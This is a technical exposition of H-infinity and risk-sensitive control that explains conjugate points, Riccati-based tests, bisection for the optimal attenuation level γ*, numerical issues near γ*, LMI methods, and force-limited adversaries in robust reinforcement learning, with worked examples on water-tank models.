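A saddle point can exist despite a conjugate point if the conjugate point is what Bernhard calls even, meaning that the Riccati solution is positive definite on both sides of it. The feedback gain becomes infinite as the conjugate point approaches, but the state shrinks at the same time, and their product, the control, stays finite. In x' = u + w the conjugate point is not even, because the tangent returns from infinity with a negative sign. In a one-dimensional game, an even conjugate point requires coefficients that change over time, so that the controller has the advantage before the conjugate point and the disturbance player has it afterwards.

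### What the controller observes

Suppose the controller must fix its whole pumping schedule in advance. The schedule shifts the level by a known amount but does not change how the level responds to w, so the coefficient of the quadratic term is the same as with no pumping. The relevant gain is the norm of the Volterra operator, which integrates w to give x. *The norm of the resolvent of the Volterra operator* (Ransford, 2022) gives this norm as 2/π on an interval of length one. On an interval of length T the norm is T times larger, so a controller without feedback needs γ above 2T/π.

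Bernhard's theory gives the same answer through a second Riccati equation, which leaves out the control term. Here the equation is dP/dτ = 1 + γ⁻²P², and its solution, γ tan(τ/γ), becomes infinite at τ = πγ/2.

| Length of the game, T | γ* with feedback | γ* without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.79 | 1.27 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 3.18 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 6.37 |

In a very short game feedback hardly helps, because the controller has little to react to before the end. It matters much more in a long game, because without it a steady inflow keeps accumulating. In an endless game without feedback, no finite γ is enough. The worst signal without feedback is cos(πt/2T), a quarter of a cosine wave and one of the singular functions of the Volterra operator given in *On Krylov solutions to infinite-dimensional inverse linear problems* (2018). It is strongest at the start,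 since early inflow stays in the tank longest.

Between these extremes lie controllers that see the state only now and then. *Optimum H∞ designs under sampled state measurements* (1992) treats this case, in which a family of Riccati equations determines the best attenuation level through their conjugate points. In the endless game x' = u + w, suppose the controller sees the level once every h units of time. Between two observations it has no feedback, so the equation without the control term applies. That equation starts from the endless game's P at the later observation and has to stay finite back to the earlier one, which requires

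h < γ arccos(1/γ)

For h = 1 this gives a γ* of about 1.35, compared with 1 under continuous observation. Measurement timing can therefore be part of the design. In *Optimal sampling schedules for h2 and h∞ state-feedback control*, Antunes and Hespanha look for the periodic schedules that minimize the closed-loop norm at a given average sampling interval.

Measurement errors raise the threshold too. When the controller sees only a noisy signal, Doyle and colleagues add a second Riccati equation for estimating the state. Its solution Y and the control solution P must both exist and be nonnegative, and the largest eigenvalue of PY must be below γ². Doyle and colleagues expect this last condition to fail first in most cases. As γ falls, P and Y both grow, and their product can pass the limit while each is still finite. Suppose x' = u + w and the measurement error is part of the disturbance,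 with the same penalty as w. Both solutions then equal (1 − γ⁻²)^(−1/2), so the condition becomes 1/(1 − γ⁻²) < γ², and γ* rises from 1 to √2.

### Who moves first

More information does not always lower the threshold. Suppose the controller in x' = u + w knows the entire future inflow before the game starts, and the inflow is the quarter cosine with T = 1. The objective weights squared pumping and squared level error equally, so the best reply cancels only 29 percent of the inflow. The output energy is then 0.288 times the disturbance energy, a gain of 0.54, which is exactly γ*(1) with feedback. The lower value therefore becomes infinite at the same γ as the upper value, and knowing the future inflow does not lower the threshold here.

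In discrete time, the order of moves within a step matters. The tank's controller sets the pump before the rain of that step arrives, and its γ* is 1.41. If it could measure the rain first, it could pump out the existing excess and the new rain together. The level would then stay at its target, and γ* would be 1. So at γ = 1.3, the tank game from rest has an infinite upper value and a lower value of zero.

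A similar gap appears when neither player can react to the other during the game. Zhang, Deng and Xi, in *On the Value of Two-person Zero-sum Linear Quadratic Differential Games*, study x' = x + u + v from rest over one unit of time, where v is the disturbance and the payoff is the integral of 2x² + u² − v². If the disturbance player commits first, the controller can answer with u = −v, which keeps the state at zero and makes the u² and v² terms cancel, so the lower value is zero. If the controller commits first, a constant disturbance of 1 adds about 1.52 to the payoff through the state and subtracts only 1 through the −v² term. Larger disturbances raise the payoff without limit, so the upper value is infinite. With feedback, the same game has a finite value for any length of game, because the two players' terms cancel in the Riccati equation and its solution, e^(2τ) − 1, stays finite. Zhang,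 Deng and Xi also prove that, for schedules fixed in advance, the upper and lower values are equal whenever both are finite, so a gap between them means that at least one is infinite.

### How the test fails in an endless game

In an endless game there is no time at which P blows up, and the test is whether the Riccati equation has a suitable constant solution. Stability then becomes a separate concern, as Başar and Bernhard (2008), in *Conjugate Points and Existence of Value*, note. A suitable solution must be stabilizing, which means that the state decays when both players follow their rules. Doyle and colleagues describe how this test can fail as γ falls, and the systems x' = ax + u + w show each case. The Riccati equation is

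1 + 2aP − (1 − γ⁻²)P² = 0

and its stabilizing solution is P = 1/(s − a), where s = √(a² + 1 − γ⁻²) is the rate at which the state decays.

With a = −1, the level returns to its target even without a pump. As γ falls, s shrinks and reaches zero at γ = 0.71, while P rises only to 1. Below this γ, s is imaginary, so no real solution exists. At the threshold the state stops decaying, as in the degenerate system x⁺ = 0.5x + u + w. Doyle and colleagues add that when the test fails in this way, even a controller that leaves the system unstable would do no better.

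With a = 1, the water level runs away from its target by itself. P becomes infinite as γ falls to 1, because s falls to a. Between γ = 0.71 and γ = 1 the equation has a stabilizing solution, but it is negative. The game's value cannot be negative, because the disturbance player can always do nothing and leave the controller with a cost of at least zero. At γ = 0.8, for example, the solution is P ≈ −2.95, and the rule u = −Px pumps water in when the level is already too high. The closed loop is unstable, yet the sine-wave formula gives an amplification of 0.79, which appears to meet the required bound of 0.8. The sign of P therefore matters in practice, because the frequency calculation alone does not reveal the instability.

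The discrete tank fails in another way. At γ = 1.3 its Riccati equation has a positive, stabilizing solution, P ≈ 2.14, but this exceeds the penalty coefficient γ² = 1.69. The disturbance player's problem at each step is therefore no longer concave, and its payoff grows without bound as the push grows. *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Linear-Quadratic Control* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) includes this condition in its discrete-time test: a controller with a finite value exists if and only if a Riccati solution satisfies 0 ≤ P < γ²I. The paper's game also includes random noise, which does not affect the condition. Continuous time needs no such upper limit on P because a push w barely moves the state in an instant, so its immediate effect on the value is only proportional to w, while the penalty grows with w².

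Each of these tests gives a yes or a no at a chosen γ, so a computer can find γ* by bisection.

### The controller close to γ*

How the test fails also determines what becomes of the controller as γ approaches γ*:

| System | γ* | What happens to P at γ* | Controller's gain near γ* |
|---|---|---|---|
| x' = −x + u + w | 0.71 | finite, but no longer stabilizing | 1 |
| x' = u + w | 1 | becomes infinite | grows without limit |
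| x' = x + u + w | 1 | becomes infinite | grows without limit |
| Tank, x⁺ = x + u + w | 1.41 | reaches γ² | 1 |
| x⁺ = 0.5x + u + w, cost 0.2x² + u² | 0.67 | finite, but no longer stabilizing | 0.4 |

In x' = u + w, a steady inflow w forces the pump u to work at the same rate in the long run, whatever the controller does. The pumping alone gives a gain of 1 from the disturbance, and any remaining error in the level adds to it. Only an infinite feedback gain would remove this error entirely, and a pump controlled that way would respond violently to the smallest sensor error and soon reach its maximum capacity. A designer who settles for γ = 1.1 needs a feedback gain of only 2.4.

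With a = −1, the gain rises only from 0.41 under LQR to 1 at γ*, and below γ* no solution exists. A gain that grows without bound is therefore not a reliable sign that γ is close to its limit. Where the gain stays finite, as in the tank, γ* itself can be used as a design target.

### The same threshold in risk-sensitive control

The threshold also appears in a field with no opponent. Risk-sensitive control assumes random noise, as LQR does, but gives bad outcomes extra weight. Instead of the average of the cost C, it minimizes

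(1/θ) log E exp(θC)

where E denotes the average over the noise and θ > 0 is the risk parameter. As θ tends to zero this becomes the ordinary average. Stanford's *Linear Exponential Quadratic Regulator*, a set of lecture slides, solves the problem for linear systems with Gaussian noise, taking C as half the usual sum of squares.

One step of the tank shows the connection with the game. Let the noise w have variance one, so that its probability density is proportional to exp(−w²/2), and let the cost to come be ½M(y + w)². Up to a constant, the average of the exponential is then

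∫ exp( (θ/2)[M(y + w)² − θ⁻¹w²] ) dw

The expression in square brackets is the payoff of the disturbance game with γ² = 1/θ. The integral is finite if M is below 1/θ. Otherwise, it is infinite, because the exponential cost of large disturbances grows at least as fast as their probability falls. For the controller, the slides replace P by P + θP(W⁻¹ − θP)⁻¹P, where W is the noise covariance. If W is the identity and θ = γ⁻², this is the matrix F of the disturbance game, so both problems have the same optimal gain.

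*Risk-Sensitive Optimal Control of Quantum Systems* states the same relation, γ² = 1/μ for a risk parameter μ, and economists use a version with the opposite sign. The constant depends on convention. With noise of variance σ², the relation becomes γ² = 1/(θσ²), and omitting the factor of one half from the cost changes the constant again. Under the slides' convention, the endless tank game breaks down at θ = 1/2, and θ = 1/4 gives the controller for γ = 2, which has a gain of 0.758.

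Whittle, who developed much of this theory, called the failure "neurotic breakdown". If θ is too large, the risk-weighted cost is infinite under every policy, so the criterion can no longer rank them. Moehle (2021), in *Risk-Sensitive Model Predictive Control*, describes Whittle's interpretation of the problem as a game between a planner and "nature". Nature chooses a disturbance that does a lot of damage but is still reasonably plausible. This gives the energy charge a meaning that it lacks in the pure game. Real rain does not ration its energy, but if it is Gaussian, large amounts are improbable, and the logarithm of their probability falls with the square of their size. (Moehle also mentions a "euphoric breakdown", in which a risk-seeking criterion becomes minus infinity.)

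Risk aversion affects performance well before the breakdown. In an example from Stanford, raising θ from 0 to 1.25 increases the average cost from 0.320 to 0.335 and lowers its standard deviation from 0.387 to 0.354. Raising θ further to 2 increases the average much more, to 0.386, but lowers the standard deviation only to 0.348. *Linear Quadratic Control with Risk Constraints* (2021) compares the exponential criterion with a different risk-aware controller. The two behave alike for small θ. As θ rises, the exponential controller holds the state more tightly and uses more control effort. Near the breakdown it is no longer well behaved, whereas the alternative works at every setting of its own risk parameter.

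### What an infinite payoff means for a real machine

With K = 1 the water tank is stable at every γ, since changing γ in the design program does not change the tank. A disturbance of energy α produces an output energy of at most 2α. At γ = 1.3 the game subtracts 1.69α from the output energy, so the payoff is at most 0.31α. The payoff can grow without limit only because the game puts no limit on α. If the disturbance energy has a fixed limit, the worst-case cost is always finite, and Mannini and colleagues show that an optimal controller always exists. A trained adversary with a force limit also cannot produce an infinite payoff in a finite episode, so an adversary that is too strong must have other effects, such as an agent that stops learning.

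Physically, the breakdown concerns the gain, which is a ratio. If γ is below γ*, every linear controller has some disturbance whose gain exceeds γ, and scaling that disturbance down leaves its gain unchanged. Under K = 1, a steady drizzle of 0.01 units per step violates the bound γ = 1.3 just as a flood does, if it lasts long enough. The failure therefore occurs even with small disturbances, where the linear model is accurate.

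Results for nonlinear systems support this local reading. *On a state space approach to nonlinear H∞ control* shows, roughly, that a smooth nonlinear system can meet a given γ if linear feedback achieves it for the system linearized at its equilibrium. Pan and Başar add small nonlinear terms to a linear system whose state the controller observes exactly. They prove that γ* for the combined system approaches the linear system's γ* as these terms vanish, under an additional condition on the final cost when the game has a fixed end. A controller designed for a level above γ* also keeps that level as long as the nonlinear terms stay below a computable threshold. The nonlinear part of the dynamics must have a small coefficient and grow at most in proportion to the state.

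For large disturbances, however, the linear model can be wrong in either direction. It can exaggerate the damage because a real tank overflows at some height. If the penalty stops growing there, the payoff stays finite at any γ. Similarly, in risk-sensitive control, the exponential criterion is well defined for every θ if the dynamics are bounded, according to *On the Convergence of the Iterative Linear Exponential Quadratic Gaussian Algorithm* (2019). A finite value is not necessarily reassuring, though. Below γ*, the linear model's disturbance player keeps adding water until something outside the model stops it, so the worst case in a real tank may be a full tank.

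A danger can also be missing from the model. Take the unstable system x' = x + u + w with a pump whose maximum rate is 1. Once a disturbance has pushed x above 1, the state keeps growing even if the disturbance stops and the pump runs at full power. A finite disturbance can cause this whether the design used γ = 1.1 or γ = 10, although the linear game has a finite value at both levels.

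## Finding the optimal level by bisection

A few systems, such as x' = u + w, have a formula for γ*. For the rest, repeatedly testing whether any controller meets a chosen level γ is enough to find γ* to any precision. A controller that keeps the output to at most 0.9 times the disturbance also keeps it to at most 1.0 times the disturbance. A controller that meets one attenuation level therefore meets every larger one, so as γ rises from zero, the answer changes from no to yes exactly once, at γ*.

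Doyle and colleagues note that the Riccati solution P never increases when γ rises. In a test such as P < γ², the right side grows with γ while the left side does not, so the two can cross only once. Doyle and colleagues also compare finding the optimal level with finding the largest singular value of a matrix, the most by which the matrix can stretch a vector. A finite calculation decides whether that value is below γ, but finding the value itself takes an iterative method.

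### The steps of the search

Bisection keeps a lower level that fails the test and an upper level that passes it, and repeatedly halves the gap between them:

1. Choose the starting bracket. Zero is always a safe lower end. The norm of any stabilizing controller, such as the LQR controller, will do as the upper end.
2. Take the midpoint as γ and solve the Riccati equation.
3. Check the conditions. The solution must exist, be nonnegative and be stabilizing, and in discrete time it must also stay below the limit set by γ².
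4. If all the conditions hold, the midpoint becomes the new upper end. Otherwise it becomes the new lower end.
5. Stop when the gap is smaller than the tolerance, and compute the controller at the upper end, the lowest level known to pass.

*Algorithms for H-Infinity Optimization* (Megretski, 2004) describes how MATLAB's hinfsyn function carries out this procedure. The function tests the upper end first, because bisection cannot start without a level that passes. MathWorks' MATLAB documentation still describes a bisection of this kind, under its usual name, γ-iteration.

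When no upper bound is known, the search can find one by doubling a lower bound until the test succeeds. Damm, Benner and Hauth (2017), in *Computing the stochastic H∞-norm*, do this for systems in which random noise multiplies the state. They start from the norm of the same system without the noise, which is never larger than the stochastic norm.

Bisection takes log₂((b − a)/ε) tests, rounded up, to narrow a bracket from a to b to a tolerance ε. For a bracket from 0 to 1.44, that is 8 tests for a tolerance of 0.01 and 21 for one millionth. Each further decimal place requires three or four more tests.

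### A one-state system worked through

The following system is small enough to check by hand, and researchers have also used it to test adversarial training:

x⁺ = 2.7x − 0.45u − 0.15w

So A = 2.7, B = −0.45 and C = −0.15, and each step costs x² + u² (Q = R = 1). Without control, the state nearly triples at every step. Multiplying out the discrete-time Riccati equation gives a quadratic equation for P:

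sP² − (6.29 + s)P − 1 = 0, with s = 0.2025 − 0.0225/γ²

Here B² = 0.2025 and C² = 0.0225. The level γ passes if the positive solution P satisfies C²P < γ². This is the condition P < γ²I from Lee and colleagues, adjusted for a disturbance that enters through C.

Starting from the bracket 0 to 1.44, whose upper end passes the test, seven steps give:

| γ tested | P | C²P | γ² | Result | New bracket |
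|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.72 | 40.69 | 0.916 | 0.518 | fails | 0.72 to 1.44 |
| 1.08 | 35.49 | 0.798 | 1.166 | passes | 0.72 to 1.08 |
| 0.90 | 37.15 | 0.836 | 0.810 | fails | 0.90 to 1.08 |
| 0.99 | 36.19 | 0.814 | 0.980 | passes | 0.90 to 0.99 |
| 0.945 | 36.63 | 0.824 | 0.893 | passes | 0.90 to 0.945 |
| 0.9225 | 36.88 | 0.830 | 0.851 | passes | 0.90 to 0.9225 |
| 0.91125 | 37.01 | 0.8328 | 0.8304 | fails | 0.91125 to 0.9225 |

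The Riccati equation has a positive, stabilizing solution in every row, including those that fail. A program that checked only for such a solution would accept γ = 0.72 and continue down to γ = 1/3, where s reaches zero and P becomes infinite. The comparison with γ² stops the search at the right level.

This system also has an exact answer to check against. At the threshold C²P equals γ², so in the factor Λ = 1 + B²P/R − γ⁻²C²P the first and last terms cancel, leaving B²P/R. The Riccati equation P = Q + A²P/Λ then becomes

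P = Q + A²R/B² = 1 + 36 = 37

and therefore

γ* = √(C²(Q + A²R/B²)) = √0.8325 ≈ 0.9124

which lies inside the last bracket. For this system the controller's gain is K = −(P − 1)/6. It is −5.20 under LQR, −5.98 at γ = 0.9225 and −6 at γ*. The last value equals A/B, which makes A − BK zero. The control then cancels the whole known state in one step, just as K = 1 does in the tank.

The formula for γ* depends on which condition fails. In the degenerate system x⁺ = 0.5x + u + w, with a cost of 0.2x² + u², the same formula gives 0.671, but the true γ* is 0.667 because the solution stops being stabilizing first. Bisection works without advance knowledge of which condition will fail, as long as it checks them all.

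### The norm of a controller that is already fixed

The search for γ* covers all controllers at once. Finding the H-infinity norm of one given controller is a separate search, although it also tries values of γ. The controller from the last passing row of the table, designed at γ = 0.9225, has a norm of 0.918. LQR's norm of 1.24 could have served as the upper end of the starting bracket.

With one state, the norm has a simple formula, |C|√(Q + RK²)/(1 − |A − BK|). In larger systems, the gain can have several peaks, and a program that computes it at a grid of frequencies can miss the highest peak if that peak is narrow. Boyd, Balakrishnan and Kabamba (1988), in *On Computing the H_infinity-norm of a Transfer Matrix*, gave a bisection method that avoids the grid and guarantees the accuracy of the result.

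In continuous time, their test builds a matrix from the closed loop and the level γ. With A_K = A − BK, its blocks are

- top row: A_K and γ⁻²CCᵀ
- bottom row: −(Q + KᵀRK) and −A_Kᵀ

This is called a Hamiltonian matrix, and its eigenvalues come in pairs λ and −λ. A purely imaginary eigenvalue iω means that one of the closed loop's singular values equals γ at frequency ω. With a single disturbance, the only singular value is the gain itself. If the closed loop is stable and no eigenvalue is purely imaginary, the gain stays below γ at every frequency, so the norm is below γ.

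For x' = u + w with u = −x, the rows of the matrix are (−1, γ⁻²) and (−2, 1), and its eigenvalues satisfy

λ² = 1 − 2/γ²

At γ = 2 the eigenvalues of the Hamiltonian matrix are real, so the norm is below 2. At γ = 1 they are ±i, so the gain equals 1 at frequency 1 and the norm is at least 1. The eigenvalues change from imaginary to real at γ = √2, which is the norm.

These eigenvalues also locate the frequencies at which the gain crosses γ. Boyd and Balakrishnan (1990), in *A Regularity Result for the Singular Values of a Transfer Matrix*, and independently Bruinsma and Steinbuch, in the same year, used these frequencies in faster methods that need only the lower end of the bracket. The methods start from a γ below the norm, find the frequency intervals in which the gain exceeds it, compute the gain at the midpoint of each interval, and take the highest result as the next γ. In the example,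 γ = 1 gives the interval from −1 to 1. Its midpoint is 0, where the gain is √2, so a single step finds the norm. One more eigenvalue test confirms that the gain is no higher at any other frequency.

Symmetry made it possible to find the norm in one step, but the method is also fast in general. Near a peak, the gain curve is close to a parabola, and a parabola peaks at the midpoint of the interval where it exceeds a given level. The number of correct digits therefore roughly doubles with each step, whereas bisection gains one binary digit. Mitchell and Overton (2021), in *On Properties of Univariate Max Functions at Local Maximizers*, explain why this holds even where two singular values meet at the peak. The largest singular value is always smooth enough for the argument at a maximum, although the larger of two smooth curves can in general have a kink where they cross.

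Benner and Mitchell (2018), in *Faster and more accurate computation of the H∞ norm via optimization*, reduced the number of eigenvalue tests further. Between tests, they use a standard optimization method to find the nearest peak in the gain. This saves time because computing the gain at one frequency is much faster than an eigenvalue test, by a factor of 78 to 119 for random systems with 400 states and ten inputs and outputs. They also describe the discrete-time version, in which eigenvalues on the unit circle replace imaginary ones.

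Accuracy matters most when the norm is computed as part of a larger search. The program HIFOO designs controllers of a fixed size by adjusting their parameters to lower the norm directly. Benner and Mitchell report a comment in its source code that MATLAB's default tolerance of 0.01 is "too crude". Errors in the computed norm can make it appear to jump between neighbouring controllers, and the optimizer may then break down.

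### When the controller has only measurements

A controller that sees only a noisy measurement requires a longer list of checks at each γ. Let the system be x' = Ax + Bu + Cw and the measurement y = Dx + v, and count the measurement error v as part of the disturbance. With R equal to the identity, P solves the same Riccati equation as when the controller sees the state, and Y solves the matching equation for estimation:

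AY + YAᵀ + CCᵀ = Y(DᵀD − γ⁻²Q)Y

Under standard technical assumptions, Doyle and colleagues prove that some controller keeps the norm strictly below γ if and only if the control equation has a stabilizing solution P ≥ 0, the estimation equation has a stabilizing solution Y ≥ 0, and ρ(PY) < γ², where the spectral radius ρ is the largest absolute value of an eigenvalue. Y and ρ(PY), like P, never increase when γ rises, so bisection works as before.

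For the system x' = u + w with y = x + v, γ* is √2. At γ = 1.2, both equations have good solutions, P = Y = 1.81, but their product, 3.27, exceeds γ² = 1.44, so the level fails. At γ = 1.5, the product is 1.8, which is below γ² = 2.25, so the level passes. A program that checked only the two equations would converge to 1, a level that no controller can achieve.

A Riccati equation sometimes fails before the condition on the product PY does, although Doyle and colleagues expect the product condition to fail first in most systems. *H-Infinity Norm Calculation via a State Space Formulation*, a Virginia Tech thesis, gives numerical cases. It also happens in the stable, weakly disturbed system x' = −x + u + 0.5w with y = x + v. The estimation equation loses its stabilizing solution at γ = 0.447, where PY is 0.134, well below γ² = 0.2.

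If all three conditions hold, the solutions also give a controller. It keeps an estimate x̂ of the state and updates it by

x̂' = Ax̂ + Bu + Cŵ + ZYDᵀ(y − Dx̂), with u = −BᵀPx̂ and ŵ = γ⁻²CᵀPx̂

The controller applies the control law from the full-information game to the state estimate. The term Cŵ updates the estimate as if the worst disturbance were acting, and the last term corrects the estimate towards the measurement. The factor Z = (I − γ⁻²YP)⁻¹ strengthens this correction.

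### Extreme gains and rounding errors

The factor Z becomes infinite when ρ(PY) reaches γ². In the example with γ* = √2, the gain on the measurement, ZY, is 1 when γ is very large, 1.7 at γ = 2, 6.7 at γ = 1.5 and 87 at γ = 1.42. The control gain P stays at about 1.4 near the threshold. At γ = 1.42, a sensor error of 0.01 pushes the estimate away at a rate of 0.87 per unit of time. This sensitivity comes from the design and would remain even if the calculation were exact.

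Rounding errors also cause trouble near γ*. Benner, Byers and colleagues report in *A robust numerical method for the γ-iteration in H∞ control* (2006) that as γ approaches γ*, one of the two Riccati solutions often either grows without bound or becomes ill-conditioned, so tiny errors in the input cause large errors in the result. In one of their examples, γ* is 0.5 and the control solution is proportional to 1/(1 − 1/(4γ²)), which rises from about 26 at γ = 0.51 to about 2,500 at γ = 0.5001. The estimation solution is zero throughout, so the product PY is also zero and can't be used to detect this growth.

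Many solvers compute P from the stable eigenvalues of a Hamiltonian matrix. For x' = −x + u + w with the state fully observed, the eigenvalues are s and −s, where s = √(2 − γ⁻²), and they meet at zero when γ reaches γ* = 0.707. A rounding error near that point can move an eigenvalue to the wrong side of the imaginary axis or make the pair imaginary. The solver may then build P from the wrong eigenvalues or report that no solution exists.

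Bisection never returns to a discarded half, so it cannot correct a wrong answer. If the test rejects an attainable level, the search settles on a level that is higher than necessary but still attainable. Accepting an unattainable level is worse, because the upper end of the interval is then below γ* and the final controller cannot meet it. A separate calculation of the finished closed loop's norm exposes this error. Octave's hinfsyn function returns this norm along with estimates of how well conditioned the Riccati equations were.

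The eigenvalue s also falls very steeply near the threshold. It is 0.20 when γ is one percent above γ* and still 0.02 when γ is a hundredth of a percent above. Damm and colleagues considered replacing bisection with extrapolation, which would use a few tests to predict where a quantity like s reaches its critical value, but the curves were too steep near that value for this to look promising. Bisection uses only the yes-or-no result of each test, so the steepness does not slow it down.

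Benner and colleagues deal with the rounding errors by avoiding P. Their method solves a larger eigenvalue problem without forming the troublesome matrices, using algorithms that keep the eigenvalues in exact pairs. It can therefore work closer to γ* than a standard solver, but the controller near γ* still has the same extreme gains.

### Why designers stop above γ*

Designers usually treat γ* as a lower limit and choose a somewhat larger γ. The MathWorks documentation suggests specifying a target level when the application doesn't need the best possible performance, since the resulting controller can have smaller gains and better numerical conditioning. Octave's documentation also describes suboptimal controllers as preferable, for stability reasons.

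Megretski adds a reason unrelated to computation. At γ*, the optimal closed loop has the same largest gain at every frequency, because lowering the highest peak as far as possible raises the gain at other frequencies until the curve is flat. In the one-state system, for example, the gain under LQR is 1.24 for a steady disturbance and 0.58 for one that changes sign at every step. With K = −6, it is 0.91 for both.

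In Megretski's example, the task is to cancel an error signal that has a gain of 1 at frequency zero and fades at high frequencies. The only optimal filter multiplies the measurement by one half, which leaves an error with a gain of exactly 0.5 at all frequencies. A filter that does nothing would leave a smaller error at every frequency above 1.73, and it also has the lowest average error of any filter. Real systems often have fast sensor noise, and their models are least reliable at high frequencies, so a flat gain can be undesirable. A level slightly above γ* allows the gain to fall off.

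With several controls or sensors, there can also be many optimal controllers. If one part of the system determines the worst case, the controller for another part can vary without changing the norm, so γ* does not determine which optimal controller to use.

### Minimizing γ² directly

The search over γ can be avoided by treating γ² as one of the unknowns. Consider one state and a fixed gain K. The bound on the norm follows if the closed loop is stable and some number p > 0 satisfies, for every x and w,

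p(x⁺)² − px² + x² + u² − γ²w² ≤ 0

Adding these inequalities over time gives the bound, as in the proof of the guarantee from rest. With K fixed, the inequality is linear in the unknowns p and γ². In the one-state system with K = −6, the next state is −0.15w, and the inequality splits into two conditions, p ≥ 37 and γ² ≥ 0.0225p. The smallest γ² is therefore 0.8325, the same value as before.

In larger systems, p becomes a matrix and the condition becomes a linear matrix inequality (LMI), which requires a matrix whose entries depend linearly on the unknowns to be positive or negative definite. If the controller K is also unknown, the condition contains products such as pK². Changing the unknowns (to 1/p and K/p for one state) and rewriting the condition as an inequality on a larger matrix makes it linear again. Minimizing γ² under such constraints is a convex problem, so any local minimum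 is also a global minimum.

Mehrmann and Petkov (2005), in *Evaluation of Numerical Methods for Discrete-Time H∞ Optimization*, compared the two approaches. Their LMI method for controllers with noisy measurements has two unknown matrices, which correspond to scaled inverses of the Riccati solutions, and three inequalities, one of which replaces the condition on PY. The method also applies to systems that violate the assumptions of the Riccati formulas, for example when some of the control is not penalized.

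One of Mehrmann and Petkov's test systems has three states, and the control u = −y cancels the disturbance completely, so γ* is zero. The LMI program reached 2.4 × 10⁻¹² and returned exactly this controller. A Riccati program from the same toolbox needed a much looser tolerance and stopped at 0.0033. But another Riccati program found a working controller at about 2 × 10⁻⁸, so the quality of the code mattered as well as the method. Mehrmann and Petkov conclude from all their experiments that LMI methods are much more reliable but need much more computation.

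Solving an LMI takes more computation because it has many unknowns. The work grows with the sixth power of the number of states, compared with the third power for a Riccati solution. Damm and colleagues timed both an LMI solver and their bisection on systems with multiplicative noise. At 10 states, the LMI solver took 0.11 seconds and the bisection took 4.4 seconds. At 80 states, the LMI solver took 2,030 seconds and the bisection took 157 seconds.

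LMIs do not remove the difficulty near γ* either. Computing the controller from the solution involves a matrix that can be nearly singular, in which case the controller reacts very fast and can become numerically unstable. Mehrmann and Petkov suggest increasing γ to avoid this.

### Bisection with a less certain test

Bisection on γ is also useful in problems that no Riccati equation solves. Hillebrecht and Unger (2025) use it in *H∞ model order reduction for quadratic output systems* to replace a large simulation model with a small one. In the linear case, γ bounds the size of the small model's output error relative to the size of the input. At each γ, an optimizer adjusts the small model to remove any error gain above γ at a set of sampled frequencies. The search then moves to a lower γ if the optimizer succeeds and to a higher one if some excess remains.

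This test is less certain than a Riccati test. The optimization is not convex, so a failure may only mean that the optimizer is stuck in a local minimum. Hillebrecht and Unger therefore modified the bisection to reset the lower end of the bracket to its starting value a fixed number of times and retry low levels. They had noticed that raising γ relaxes the problem and lets the optimizer move to a different local minimum, from which a level that failed earlier may succeed. A success is also uncertain, because the test checks only the sampled frequencies, and the error may be larger between them.

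## Force limits and other caps on a trained adversary

A simulated walking robot has no Riccati equation, so bisection cannot find a γ* for it, and the experimenter has to choose the adversary's strength. In robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL), Pinto and colleagues capped the force the adversary can apply at each step. Later researchers capped other quantities, such as the adversary's share of each action or the number of steps at which it may act.

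### How RARL trains the two policies

At every step, each policy receives the state and outputs an action. The agent's action drives the robot's joints, and the adversary's action is a set of forces on fixed points of the body. The simulator then applies both.

The agent's policy first trains for several rounds against a fixed adversary. Then the agent's policy stays fixed while the adversary's policy trains against it, which is the inner problem of the game. The cycle repeats until neither improves much. Because the adversary keeps adapting, the agent cannot rely on learning to cancel one pattern of pushes.

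Pinto and colleagues tested the method on five simulated robots. For each task they trained 50 policies from different random starting points, and they compared RARL with the same learning method without an adversary. The scores below are the average total rewards of the best policy from each method, without any disturbance:

| Robot | Where the adversary pushes | Best policy without adversary | Best RARL policy |
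|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum on a cart | centre of the pendulum | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| HalfCheetah (two legs) | torso and both feet | 5,093 | 5,444 |
| Swimmer (three links) | centre of the body | 358 | 354 |
| Hopper (one leg) | foot | 3,614 | 3,590 |
| Walker2d (two legs) | both feet | 5,418 | 5,854 |

The best RARL policy was slightly behind on Swimmer and Hopper, but the average over all 50 RARL policies was better on all four of the harder tasks. On Hopper, RARL's results also varied much less between training runs. Part of the benefit is therefore that fewer runs turn out badly.

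RARL agents also scored higher when Pinto and colleagues trained a new adversary against each finished agent. This test favours RARL, because its agents had trained against similar adversaries. RARL agents were also more robust to changes in body mass and friction, which is stronger evidence because both had stayed constant during training.

### The force limit and the percentile claim

A force limit of zero gives ordinary reinforcement learning, just as an infinite γ gives LQR. Pinto and colleagues interpret larger limits in terms of percentiles. Suppose that the real robot is a random draw from many possible versions, and let ρ be the agent's total reward on the version drawn. A cautious designer might maximize the average over the worst fraction p of the versions:

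E[ρ | ρ ≤ Q_p(ρ)]

Here Q_p(ρ) is the reward that a fraction p of the versions fall below. At p = 1 the objective is the ordinary average, and at p = 0.1 it covers only the worst tenth of the versions. Some methods sample many versions and train on the worst of them. In RARL the adversary finds bad outcomes without this sampling, and Pinto and colleagues claim that training against a stronger adversary optimizes for a lower percentile.

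The direction of this claim is right, because a higher limit still allows every weaker push and so cannot improve the agent's worst outcome. But a percentile requires a probability for each version of the robot, and a force limit only defines a set of allowed pushes, so the limit alone does not determine a percentile such as "the worst 5 percent". The experiments do not establish a correspondence either, because they do not compare different force limits. The percentile curves in the paper rank the trained policies by reward, so they show how reliably training succeeds.

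The paper does not report its force limits. An example in Pinto's README for the published environments sets the maximum force on the inverted pendulum to 6, without giving a unit or identifying 6 as the value used in the experiments. If the simulator uses newtons and kilograms, the pendulum's mass of 4.89 kilograms corresponds to a weight of 48 newtons, and the maximum force in the example is about an eighth of that.

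### A share of the agent's action

In *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019) let the adversary interfere with the agent's own actions, so no one has to choose where on the body it pushes. The adversary's strength is a number α between 0 and 1, which means something different in each of their two methods.

With replacement, the adversary's action replaces the agent's with probability α at each step. With mixing, the robot always executes a weighted average of the agent's action a and the adversary's action b:

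(1 − α)a + αb

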